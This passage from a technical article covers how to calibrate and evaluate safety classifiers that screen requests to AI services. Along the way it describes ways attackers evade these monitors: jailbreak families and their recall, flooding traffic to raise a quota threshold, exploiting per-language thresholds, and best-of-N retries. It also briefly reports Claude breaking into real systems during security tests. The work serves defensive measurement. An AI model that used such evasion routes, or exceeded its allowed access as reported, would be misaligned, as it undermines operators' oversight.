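| FPR on real prompts, recalibrated | 5.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Mean recall over 12 families, recalibrated | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |
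| SAA (adds an optimized suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu (translates the request) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolves jailbreak templates) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| JailJudge (a set of jailbreak prompts) | 54.8% | 87.6% | 55.0% | 51.2% |
| PAIR (a model keeps refining the attack) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |

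Some of the error on real prompts could have come from using only 200 calibration prompts, but chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on equally small samples of real prompts, the FPR was lower than with Dolly, so the kind of calibration prompt caused the higher FPR. Other detectors also exceeded their target FPR, including a linear probe that was set for 5% and reached 12.4% to 19.8% on ToxicChat.

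The curated threshold had also made recall look better than it was. On Llama-2, average recall fell from 96.5% to 57.0% after recalibration, because much of the earlier figure came from an FPR far above 5%. Recall also varied widely between attacks. The Llama-3 detector caught almost every AutoDAN attack but only one SAA attack in 500. Many attacks can score just below the threshold, so a small change in FPR can have a large effect on recall. On Llama-2, recall on SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, and setting the threshold from a small benign sample could easily produce an FPR error of that size.

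A threshold set on synthetic conversations can flag a much larger share of real ones. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) set a threshold using 183 polite, mostly two-turn conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threshold flagged 8.7% of those conversations and 90.9% of real WildChat conversations, which were longer and messier.

Thresholds don't carry over exactly, even between two collections of real conversations. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of WildChat prompts and found that they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Raising the thresholds to restore a 1% FPR there made a guard called Qwen3Guard miss more harmful requests. Of 344 harmful requests that a model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded softly, Qwen3Guard missed 245 at the original threshold and 330 at the higher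 one.

Even a service's past traffic may not resemble the traffic from its next feature. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) calibrated a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents so that it raised no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On legitimate tasks with new templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Zero alerts in 192 is consistent with a true FPR of up to about 1.5%, so chance can't explain the increase. Raising the threshold during calibration had also cut detections for one model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. A team launching a new feature should therefore check the threshold on that feature's traffic before relying on the guardrail there.

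### Repeated requests and long conversations

The planning rule assumes that every request is an independent draw, an assumption that Tong, Feng and Li list as a limitation of their method too. Real users send many similar requests. If a developer's script submits the same odd but harmless prompt 100 times in the sample, and the prompt scores high, those copies alone can fill the top 64 places and determine the threshold.

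Survey statisticians handle this by calculating how many independent cases would give the same precision as a clustered sample. If each user contributes *m* requests, and ρ is the correlation between flags on two requests from the same user, the effective sample size is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Suppose 6,400 users contribute 20 requests each and ρ is 0.1. The 128,000 requests then give the same precision as about 44,000 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 25% to 43%. Removing duplicates helps. The team can also sample one request per user, but this gives light and heavy users the same weight and so measures a different rate. To measure the per-request rate, it can keep all the requests and compute the interval by repeatedly resampling whole users.

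Each request in a long conversation is another chance to be wrongly blocked. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in *m* benign requests is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*, where *f* is the per-request FPR. At an FPR of 0.05%, that chance is 1% for 20 requests, 5% for 100, and 22% for 500. Errors in the same conversation tend to occur together, so the real figures are probably lower, with the wrong flags concentrated in fewer conversations. Still, someone who uses a coding agent all day is much more likely to be interrupted than the per-request FPR suggests.

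The direct fix is to calibrate on whole conversations. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a system that detects groups of agents scouting a computer network, takes the highest score in each of 299 benign streams of requests. For a 1% error rate, it sets the threshold at the third-highest of those 299 scores. The error rate then applies to a whole stream, provided future streams are about as long as the ones in the sample. An AI service could do the same with conversations, but a 0.05% cap would require 128,000 benign conversations, and a stricter threshold would lower recall. Since a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high score, Sheta and colleagues recommend thresholds that take length into account.

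### Groups hidden by the average

An overall FPR can look fine while one group of users gets far more than its share of wrong blocks. Suppose 1% of the running service's benign traffic is in a language where the FPR is 1%, which means 1,000 wrong blocks a day. If the FPR for all other traffic is 0.04%, the overall FPR is still 0.05%, so the dashboard shows nothing unusual even though speakers of that language are wrongly blocked 25 times as often as other users.

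Differences of this size are realistic. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), the FPR of five small general-purpose guards rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points in Swahili and Amharic, which is 18 times the running example's cap. Turkish significantly increased the FPR of seven guards, German of five, and French of none.

False positive rates can differ even more between professions. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. A chemist doing advanced work would therefore be refused far more often than the low overall refusal rate suggests. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the errors came partly from the smaller classifiers' limited ability to interpret the chemistry.

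One response is to give each group its own threshold. For tools that detect watermarks in AI-written text, *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) distinguishes taking the quantile separately within each language from taking it once over text pooled from all languages. Separate quantiles equalize the FPR, but every group needs its own sample. A language with 1% of the service's traffic produces 100,000 requests a day, so collecting a sample of 128,000 requests takes a little over a day. For a language with 0.1% of traffic, collecting the same sample takes about 13 days.

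*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) reports that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough for ordinary text classification with a 10% error target. But under the planning rule, an error rate 200 times smaller needs 200 times as many cases for the same relative precision. The paper also shows that calibration data can mislead. When thresholds were set on one official portion of a dataset and tested on another, coverage for Moroccan Arabic was about 80% instead of the 90% target. With random splits of the same data, it stayed at 90%.

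Attackers can exploit separate thresholds for different groups. They can translate their requests into Amharic if the threshold is higher for that language, or claim to be chemists if chemists have a higher one. Before raising a threshold for one group, a team should measure how much recall it would lose there. It should measure each group's FPR even if it keeps a single threshold, because this shows where the classifier needs better training and doesn't help attackers.

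### Attacks hidden in the benign sample

Nobody can read 128,000 requests to confirm that they are benign. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of that size contains about 13 attacks, and a good classifier gives most of them scores near the top of the range, where the threshold is set. Public data have the same problem, and Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates among their supposedly benign WildChat conversations.

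Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that hidden attacks usually make a threshold too strict. If the sample contains *n*₁ attacks and *n*₀ benign cases, and *R* is the average share of those attacks that score above the threshold, the real FPR is at most

α − (*n*₁ / (*n*₀ + 1)) × (*R* − α)

In the running example, with *R* at 90%, the real FPR is about 0.041% instead of 0.05%. This loss is modest but grows with the base rate. If attacks rise to 1 in 1,000 requests, there are 10,000 a day, but the top 0.05% of all traffic is only 5,000 requests. Recall then can't exceed 50%, however good the classifier is.

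Deleting the highest scores from the sample to remove attacks would also remove the benign requests that most resemble them, which would push the FPR above the cap. Calibrating only on requests that the current filter let through has the same effect. The filter has already removed the top 0.05% of benign traffic, so a new threshold that flags 0.05% of the rest brings the total FPR to about 0.1%. The team should therefore sample from all scored requests, including blocked ones.

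Bashari and colleagues propose labelling only the highest-scoring cases and removing the confirmed attacks. In the running example, reviewing about 100 requests would cover the part of the sample that determines the threshold, and lower-scoring attacks barely affect the threshold. Their analysis assumes that nobody planted the attacks to manipulate the threshold. If planted attacks mostly score lower than benign requests, they can pull the threshold down and raise the FPR.

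A more serious mistake is to skip the benign sample and always flag a fixed share of traffic. Suppose the service flags the top 0.1% of each day's requests, about 10,000. An attacker uses throwaway accounts to send 10,000 blatantly harmful requests, which all score higher than the rest of the traffic. Traffic is now 10,010,000 requests and the quota is 10,010, so the flood leaves only ten flags for the day's other 1,000 harmful requests. The attacker loses nothing when the service blocks the flood, because it was only meant to raise the threshold so that subtler requests sent alongside it go unflagged.

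A fixed score threshold would have blocked the flood and still caught the usual 900. But a team that recalculates its threshold every week from unreviewed traffic is still exposed to the same attack, though the effect is delayed by a few days. The team can protect itself by calibrating on a reviewed sample and limiting how many requests each account contributes, though an attacker with enough accounts can get around that limit. A quota also does harm on a day with no attacks, because the service still blocks 10,000 requests, all of them benign.

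## Estimating missed attacks from few labels

A team can set a threshold from benign traffic alone, but to estimate recall it has to count both the attacks the filter caught and the ones it missed. The number caught is easy to estimate. If reviewers label 500 of the running example's 5,900 daily flags, they will find about 76 harmful ones, which implies that the filter catches about 900 attacks a day, give or take 190. The 100 misses are much harder to count because they are spread among almost 10 million passed requests.

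### Why random review fails

A random sample of 10,000 requests contains about one harmful request, and the filter has probably caught it. If the team labels 10,000 requests that the filter passed, the sample will contain no missed attacks about 90% of the time, and the estimate will be zero. Most of the rest of the time, the sample will contain exactly one, and the estimate will be about 1,000. The true number is about 100, so the estimate is always far off.

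In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculated how many labels random sampling needs. The Act, an EU law, requires online platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall. A keyword filter they built for news comments was right nearly 95% of the time but caught only 33% of toxic comments. Estimating a rate to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence takes about 9,500 labels if the rate is 1 in 100 and about 96,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 9.6 million labels, nearly everything the running filter passes in a day.

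If a random sample of *n* passed requests contains no misses, the team can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, because at that rate a sample would contain no misses only about 5% of the time. For a sample of 10,000, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 misses a day, and recall could be as low as 23%.

### Sampling by score

Stratified sampling puts more of the labels where misses are likely. The team divides passed requests into groups, called strata, according to their scores. It labels a random sample from each stratum and scales up the results:

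estimated misses = Σ *N*_h × (*x*_h / *n*_h)

Here *N*_h is the number of requests in stratum *h*, *n*_h is the number that reviewers labelled, and *x*_h is the number they found harmful. The scores only decide which requests reviewers read, so a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Suppose 60 of the 100 misses are in the grey zone, which here means the 10,000 requests that scored just below the threshold. The team has 10,000 labels to spend and uses 2,000 of them there:

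| | Grey zone | All other passed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 9.98 million |
| Actual misses | 60 | 40 |
| Requests labelled | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Misses found in a typical sample | 12 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | 60 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit | 94 | about 3,700 |

Each miss found in the grey zone represents five requests, so finding 12 gives an estimate of 60. The number found varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Two standard deviations, multiplied by five, give a margin of about 34. (Having labelled a fifth of the stratum reduces this slightly, to about 30.)

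Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on six Reddit forums, using eight strata of equal size and labelling 50 comments from each to see where more labels were needed. Stratified sampling needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling to produce equally precise estimates. But personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of comments on those forums, at least 1,500 times the rate of misses in the running example. If the running service's traffic were split into eight equal strata, each would hold about 1.25 million requests, and the 60 grey-zone misses would make up about 1 in 20,000 requests in the top stratum. The top stratum has to be much narrower when harm is this rare.

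Importance sampling applies the same idea without fixed groups. Each request *i* has its own probability of selection, π_i, and each miss that reviewers find counts as 1/π_i misses:

estimated misses = Σ 1/π_i, summed over the misses found

In the example above, each sampled grey-zone request counts as 5 because it had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, and any other sampled request counts as 1,248 because its chance was 1 in 1,248. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) uses importance sampling to count a classifier's rare false positives, which a small random sample would often miss entirely. The classifier detects matching pairs of texts, so the method samples more heavily from pairs that look alike.

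Pinterest has used importance sampling every day for more than a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even items with scores near zero some chance of selection. An AI service could use the same formula without the views.

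If some requests have no chance of selection, the estimate leaves out every miss among them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar omission in Anthropic's search for every case in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a scan with only 50% recall would still find all four about 6% of the time.

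### Misses the classifier is sure about

In the worked example, the team's best estimate is 60 misses, or 94% recall, which is close to the true recall of 90%. But the same labels are also consistent with about 3,800 misses, or 19% recall. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from requests that the classifier scored as clearly safe.

The usual margin of error is misleading here because it depends on the number of misses found, so it is zero for any stratum where reviewers found none. A standard statistics package would report 60 misses, give or take 34, and that range doesn't include the true number. The team should use the 3/*n* limit for any stratum with no misses in the sample.

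About 3% of the time, the 8,000 labels outside the grey zone will include a miss. That miss counts as 1,248, so the estimate jumps to about 1,300. Over many repetitions the estimates average 100, which is why statisticians call the method unbiased, but on most days the estimate is near 60.

Moving labels between the strata doesn't help much. The most efficient split gives each stratum a share of the labels proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Here, that split would put 96% of the labels outside the grey zone and give a standard error of about 208 misses, compared with 224 for the split in the table and 316 for random sampling. All three are larger than the number of misses the team wants to estimate. A small pilot sample would also find no misses outside the grey zone, so a team that used it to choose the split could wrongly put no labels there. Wei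 and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary benign case to each stratum's pilot results.

One way to save labels is to have people label the cases where the classifier is uncertain and rely more on its predictions elsewhere (Zrnic and Candès, *Active Statistical Inference*, 2024). This can save many labels if the classifier's confidence is a good guide to its errors. If it isn't, the estimates can become very noisy (*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, 2025).

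Liu and colleagues found that guard models are usually overconfident, which seems to make them a poor fit for this approach. A well-disguised attack may get a very low score, so reviewers who read only the grey zone will not see it.

The team can pool labels over time. If it labels 8,000 requests outside the grey zone every day for 30 days, it will find about one miss, and the upper limit for that stratum will fall from 3,700 misses a day to about 200. At a minute per label, the labeling takes 133 hours each day. Pooling also assumes that the miss rate stays the same all month, and a successful new jailbreak could change it overnight.

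A second signal, such as a different classifier or an account's history, can also help. It may flag requests that the first classifier scored as safe, and the team can make those a separate stratum. This is a good way to find misses, but the team still needs to sample the rest. If it labels 8,000 of the remaining 9.9 million requests and finds no misses, there could still be about 3,700 among the 9.9 million.

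Reviewers' mistakes also matter more in this large stratum. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 benign requests as harmful, the 8,000 labels will include about eight false misses, and the estimate will rise by about 10,000. An expert should therefore check every request there that a reviewer marks as harmful. When Pinterest's figures change suddenly, Dobi and colleagues similarly send the harmful labels that most influence the estimate to policy experts.

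### Labels made by a model

A language model can label far more requests than people can. At Pinterest, switching to a language model cut labelling costs by more than 90% and made the process about 15 times as fast. But even a good judge (a model used for labelling) produces far more false positives than there are missed attacks.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. The team runs it on all the traffic the filter passed, about 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The judge will flag 90 of the harmful requests and about 100,000 benign ones. If the team counted every flag as a miss, it would estimate the filter's recall at under 1%.

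A judge that is accurate on a test set can still raise many false flags on live traffic. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports that a model's labels for risk factors for psychological harm agreed with a human annotator's 92.4% of the time, but notes that the sample was chosen to include enough rare cases, so the figure doesn't describe the whole population. A judge that was wrong about 7.6% of benign requests on the running service would raise about 760,000 false flags a day.

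#### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978, removes the expected false positives and then allows for the cases that the test missed:

true share = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *p* is the share of cases that the judge flags, *r* is its recall and *f* is its FPR. In the example, the judge flags 100,030 requests. Subtracting 1% of all passed traffic, or 99,941, leaves 89. Dividing by 0.89 gives 100, the true number of missed attacks.

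But this works only because the example assumes an FPR of exactly 1%. If the FPR is 1.01%, the estimate rises by about 1,100 misses. A team that measured the FPR on 10,000 benign requests would know it only to within about 0.2 percentage points, so its estimate would be 100 misses, give or take 22,000. To reduce that margin to 50 misses, the team would have to label about 1.9 billion benign requests.

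The estimate can also be negative. This happens whenever the judge flags a smaller share of cases than its FPR, which would occur almost half the time in the running example. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often peer reviewers make similar points, sets negative estimates to zero. A report of zero misses would then mean only that the judge had wrongly flagged slightly fewer cases than expected.

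The correction also requires the judge's recall, which a team can't measure from a random sample that contains no misses. The team would have to use a figure from known attacks, and error rates taken from other data can be badly wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores a judge by adding its recall to the share of negative cases it gets right and subtracting one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. The lower the score, the more the correction magnifies any error in the rates. In one of Fiedler's tests, using the same rates for two models made the more accurate one look clearly worse.

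Dobi and colleagues therefore measure their judge's error rates on cases from the same sampling scheme as the main estimate. They apply the correction once the FPR is more than about a tenth of the measured prevalence. This is reasonable for content that makes up several percent of what users see. In the running example, false positives are 99.9% of what the judge flags, so the team needs the correction but can't get a useful answer from it.

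#### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't require the judge's recall or FPR. The judge labels all the traffic, people label a small random sample, and the team uses the sample to correct the judge's average error:

estimated share = (share of all traffic the judge flags) − (average of judge's label minus human label in the sample)

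Each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The method gives valid confidence intervals, at least for large samples, however bad the judge is. The sample must come from the same traffic, and the judge must not have learned from the sampled cases.

However, the intervals are narrow only if the judge is accurate, and a 1% FPR is too high here. With 10,000 human labels, the same formula gives a margin of about 19,500 misses with the judge and about 620 without it, so adding the judge makes the estimate roughly 30 times less precise. The judge's false positive count varies by chance from sample to sample, and that variation is much larger than the number of misses the team wants to measure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Here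 it reduces the margin from 22,000 to 19,500.

A later version, *PPI++* (2023), gives the judge less weight when its labels are less useful, so a bad judge no longer makes the estimate worse. In the running example, it would give the judge almost no weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. In the running example, R² is about 0.0008, so the judge saves about eight human labels in every 10,000.

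The judge is much more useful in the grey zone, where 0.6% of requests are harmful. With the same error rates, it would save about 31% of the labels. Grey-zone requests are probably harder to judge, though, and if the false positive rate there were 5%, the saving would fall to 8%. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the correction separately in each stratum, which narrowed the intervals on most of the datasets tested.

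A judge can also be used to select requests for human review. About 1 in 1,100 of its flags on live traffic is a real miss, compared with 1 in 100,000 passed requests, so reviewers who read 10,000 of the flags would find about nine misses. Some of those could be attacks that the original classifier scored as clearly safe.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic has built a judge that is practical to run on every conversation, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Right after Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude assesses whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason. This uses little extra computing power because the model has already processed the conversation.

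At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those that were high priority. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which may differ from recall on all harmful conversations. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches 78% of those. The true recall of self-assessment could then be anywhere from 62%, if it misses every harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, to 82%, if it catches them all.

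Some of the agreement may also come from harmless conversations that both systems flagged by mistake. The stronger classifier's mistakes can also distort the 1% FPR. If self-assessment catches a real attack that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts it as a false positive.

The two systems may well miss the same attacks. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic trained Claude to write these assessments using examples from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and any gaps in that model's knowledge can carry over. But the report also says that when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, self-assessment caught almost as many cases of the missing kind as before, so it can recognize some harms it was never trained to flag.

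A team could in principle use two detectors to estimate how many attacks both miss. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks. The running filter catches 900, a second detector catches 780, and both catch 702 of the same attacks. The estimated total is 900 × 780 / 702 = 1,000, which is correct. But this method assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. If the same attacks are easy for both to detect, the overlap might be 760. The estimated total would then be 924, and the team would think that its filter missed 24 attacks instead of 100.

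Self-assessment has stronger evidence as a way of finding misuse. Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a 1% FPR would produce about 100,000 false flags, too many for people to read one by one. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic instead groups the flags by customer each night and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. One search found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Grouping works well for an account like that, but it is much less likely to expose someone who makes one harmful request and never returns.

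### Other sources of labels

Teams also get labels from complaints, from people paid to attack the system and from prompts written for testing, but none of these is a random sample of live traffic.

| Source | What it can show | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Harm that someone saw and objected to | People who wanted the harmful answer don't report it |
| Appeals | Wrong blocks | Many people give up without appealing, and attackers can appeal too |
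| Red-team attacks | Recall on known methods | The mix of attacks differs from the live one |
| Synthetic data | Whether the classifier can separate clear examples | Real requests are more varied and ambiguous |
| Chargebacks | Missed payment fraud | Labels arrive late and some frauds are never reported |

User reports are weak evidence of misses even on social media, where people often see content they didn't ask for. Across Pinterest's policies, the share of views that went to violating content was only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed reports. Some people also file false reports on purpose. Appeals can help a team find wrong blocks but not misses, because an attacker whose request went through has nothing to appeal.

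Red-team attacks come with reliable labels because the people who wrote them know what they were trying to do. However, measured recall can be misleading if the test set has a different mix of attack methods from live traffic. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks that use one method and 20% of those that use another. If the first method makes up 90% of the test set, measured recall is 87.5%. If live attackers use the two equally, true recall is 57.5%. Some of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had catch rates that varied even more between methods.

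Synthetic tests differ from live use. Anthropic developed a classifier for nuclear weapons content with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Neither could share its most sensitive data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. Even with 300 benign prompts, zero false positives would be consistent with an FPR of up to 1%, or 100,000 wrong flags a day on the running service.

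When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's live traffic, it flagged some benign conversations. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of this news as attempted misuse. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled these conversations harmless. The classifier also caught harmful test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is good evidence that it works on some realistic attacks, but Anthropic published no recall or false positive rate for live traffic.

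In payment fraud, the main problem is delay. Suppose a card company's filter catches 900 frauds in a week and misses 100, and cardholders have reported 40 of the missed ones by the end of that week. The company's records then show 96% recall, but the true figure is 90%. If the company compares last week's threshold with one from three months ago, last week's will look better because fewer of its missed frauds have been reported. It should compare both periods after the same delay. AI companies can face longer delays. When Anthropic searched its security tests, it didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, until August.

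The moderation system that Markov and colleagues described in 2022 used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label next. It drew some requests at random, some from those with high scores and some from those the model was least sure about. The aim was to train a better classifier, for which a biased selection is fine. To estimate recall from such labels, a team needs to weight the results by each request's chance of selection. It has to record these probabilities when it selects the requests, because it usually can't reconstruct them later.

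## Learning about traffic that was blocked

When a filter blocks a request, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had gone through. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it for machine learning in 2017, with bail as their main example. Courts use tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detention hides these outcomes. The records therefore reveal little about how detained defendants would have behaved.

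*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of employers, who have the same problem because they see job performance only for the people they hire. In medicine the problem is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to cases where only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. If doctors mostly choose patients who already look ill for that test, they can misjudge how accurate their other tests are.

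### How retraining can undo a filter

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Michael Manapat describes a model that got worse when it was retrained. The first model blocked payments that scored above 50 out of 100. A year later, the team trained a new one with the same features, algorithm and amount of data, and it did much worse in tests and then in production. The main cause was that the first model had been blocking the fraud that the second one needed to learn from. Fraudsters had also changed their behaviour somewhat, but Manapat says this couldn't explain such a large drop.

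The same thing could happen to the running example's filter:

1. One type of attack makes up 300 of the day's 1,000 harmful requests. The filter blocks 295 of them.
2. After a month, the team retrains the classifier using only requests that passed. The training data contain 150 examples of this attack instead of 9,000.
3. Most of the remaining requests that resemble the attack are benign, so the new classifier gives the attack a low score.
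4. The team replaces the old classifier, and most of the 300 daily attacks now get through.

Tests on passed traffic may not reveal that a classifier misses this attack. The attack makes up 30% of all harmful requests but only 5% of those that passed, so missing it entirely would lower recall on the test by only five points. Payment companies eventually get chargebacks for the fraud they let through, so a missed attack reappears in their training data and a later model can learn to block it again. An AI service may never get similar labels for the harmful requests it lets through.

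### What a block hides

The team could break the loop by training on blocked cases too, but it would need to know which of them were harmful. How much it can tell depends on what the system blocked:

| Blocked case | What the team still has | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The amount, the card and other payment details | Whether the cardholder would have disputed it |
| AI request | The request | The response, the user's next step and any real harm |
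| AI response stopped partway | The request and part of the response | The rest of the response, the user's next step and any real harm |

Reviewers can usually tell from a blocked prompt what the user wanted, so they can estimate the filter's precision without letting any prompts through. Fraud analysts, by contrast, often can't label a blocked payment from its details alone, because a payment made with a stolen card can look exactly like a genuine one.

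It is harder to tell from a prompt whether blocking it prevented anything. Karne found that safety monitors mostly catch requests the model would have refused anyway. Some prompts are also ambiguous. A question about how a toxin affects the body could come from a student or a poisoner, and blocking it prevents the follow-up question that might have shown which one sent it.

### Releasing a random share

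Payment companies can estimate how many of the payments they block are fraudulent by deliberately letting some through. Manapat describes giving every payment that scores above the blocking threshold a 5% chance of release. In his made-up example, 100,000 of 1 million payments score above the threshold of 50. The company releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the precision of the block is about 80%.

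Each released payment represents 20 that scored above the threshold, so the 4,000 released frauds represent 80,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and passed. The estimated recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. When the company trains its next model, it gives each released payment a weight of 20 and every other passed payment a weight of 1. The training data then resemble the data the company would have had without a filter.

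The same method works if payments have different chances of release. As in importance sampling, the company divides 1 by each released payment's chance of release to get its weight, and

estimated precision = (total weight of released frauds) / (total weight of all released payments)

where both totals include only payments above the threshold. For this to work, the company has to record each payment's score, its chance of release, what the threshold alone would have done and what the system actually did. A payment below the threshold always passes, so its weight is 1.

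One of Manapat's examples has four payments that went through:

| Score | Chance of release | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| about 60 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

With a threshold of 50, the blocked payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. All the fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would give 100% precision with the same recall, and lowering it to 40 would give 60% precision and 100% recall. Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but with enough data the company could compare any number of thresholds or new models this way. An ordinary A/B test compares only the two models that it splits live traffic between.

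Suppose the running service releases 1% of its 5,900 daily blocks. It lets through 59 requests a day, of which nine are harmful. After 30 days, the team has 1,770 cases and can estimate the classifier's precision of 15% to within about 1.7 percentage points, but the service has let through 270 harmful requests. Reviewers could have got an equally precise estimate without letting anything through by reading 1,770 blocked prompts, which would take about 30 hours at a minute each.

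The let-through sample also gives no information about the 100 harmful requests that the filter misses each day, and there are no chargebacks to reveal them. An AI service can learn from a release how the model responds and what the user does next.

#### Repeated attempts

The weighting assumes that releases are independent, but fraudsters often try the same card several times in a row. Manapat solves this by treating the whole payment session as one case and either releasing every payment in it or blocking them all.

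An AI service has an even stronger reason to do this. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that spans many requests. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of release, an attacker who sends 300 variations has a 95% chance of getting at least one past the filter. Kramár and colleagues warned of the same risk with randomized thresholds.

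The service could instead make one random draw per account and apply the result to everything that account sends during the month. Retrying from the same account would then be pointless, though an attacker with 300 accounts would still get 300 draws. An account selected for release could also send many harmful requests, so the service would need to limit how many of that account's requests it releases.

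### Releasing fewer of the riskiest cases

A team that releases the same fraction of blocked traffic at every score lets through many cases that are almost certainly harmful and learns little from them. Stripe therefore released more payments just above the threshold, where the model's predictions were least certain, and very few with the highest scores. This reduces harm but makes the estimates noisier.

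In the running example, suppose that 4,900 of the daily blocks have moderately high scores and 300 of those are harmful. The other 1,000 have very high scores, and 600 of those are harmful. The team can release 1% of everything, or cut the rate for very high scores to 0.1%:

| Over 30 days | 1% of all blocks | 1% of moderate scores, 0.1% of very high ones |
|---|---|---|
| Requests released | 1,770 | 1,500 |
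| Harmful requests released | 270 | 108 |
| Margin of error on precision | 1.7 points | 4.2 points |

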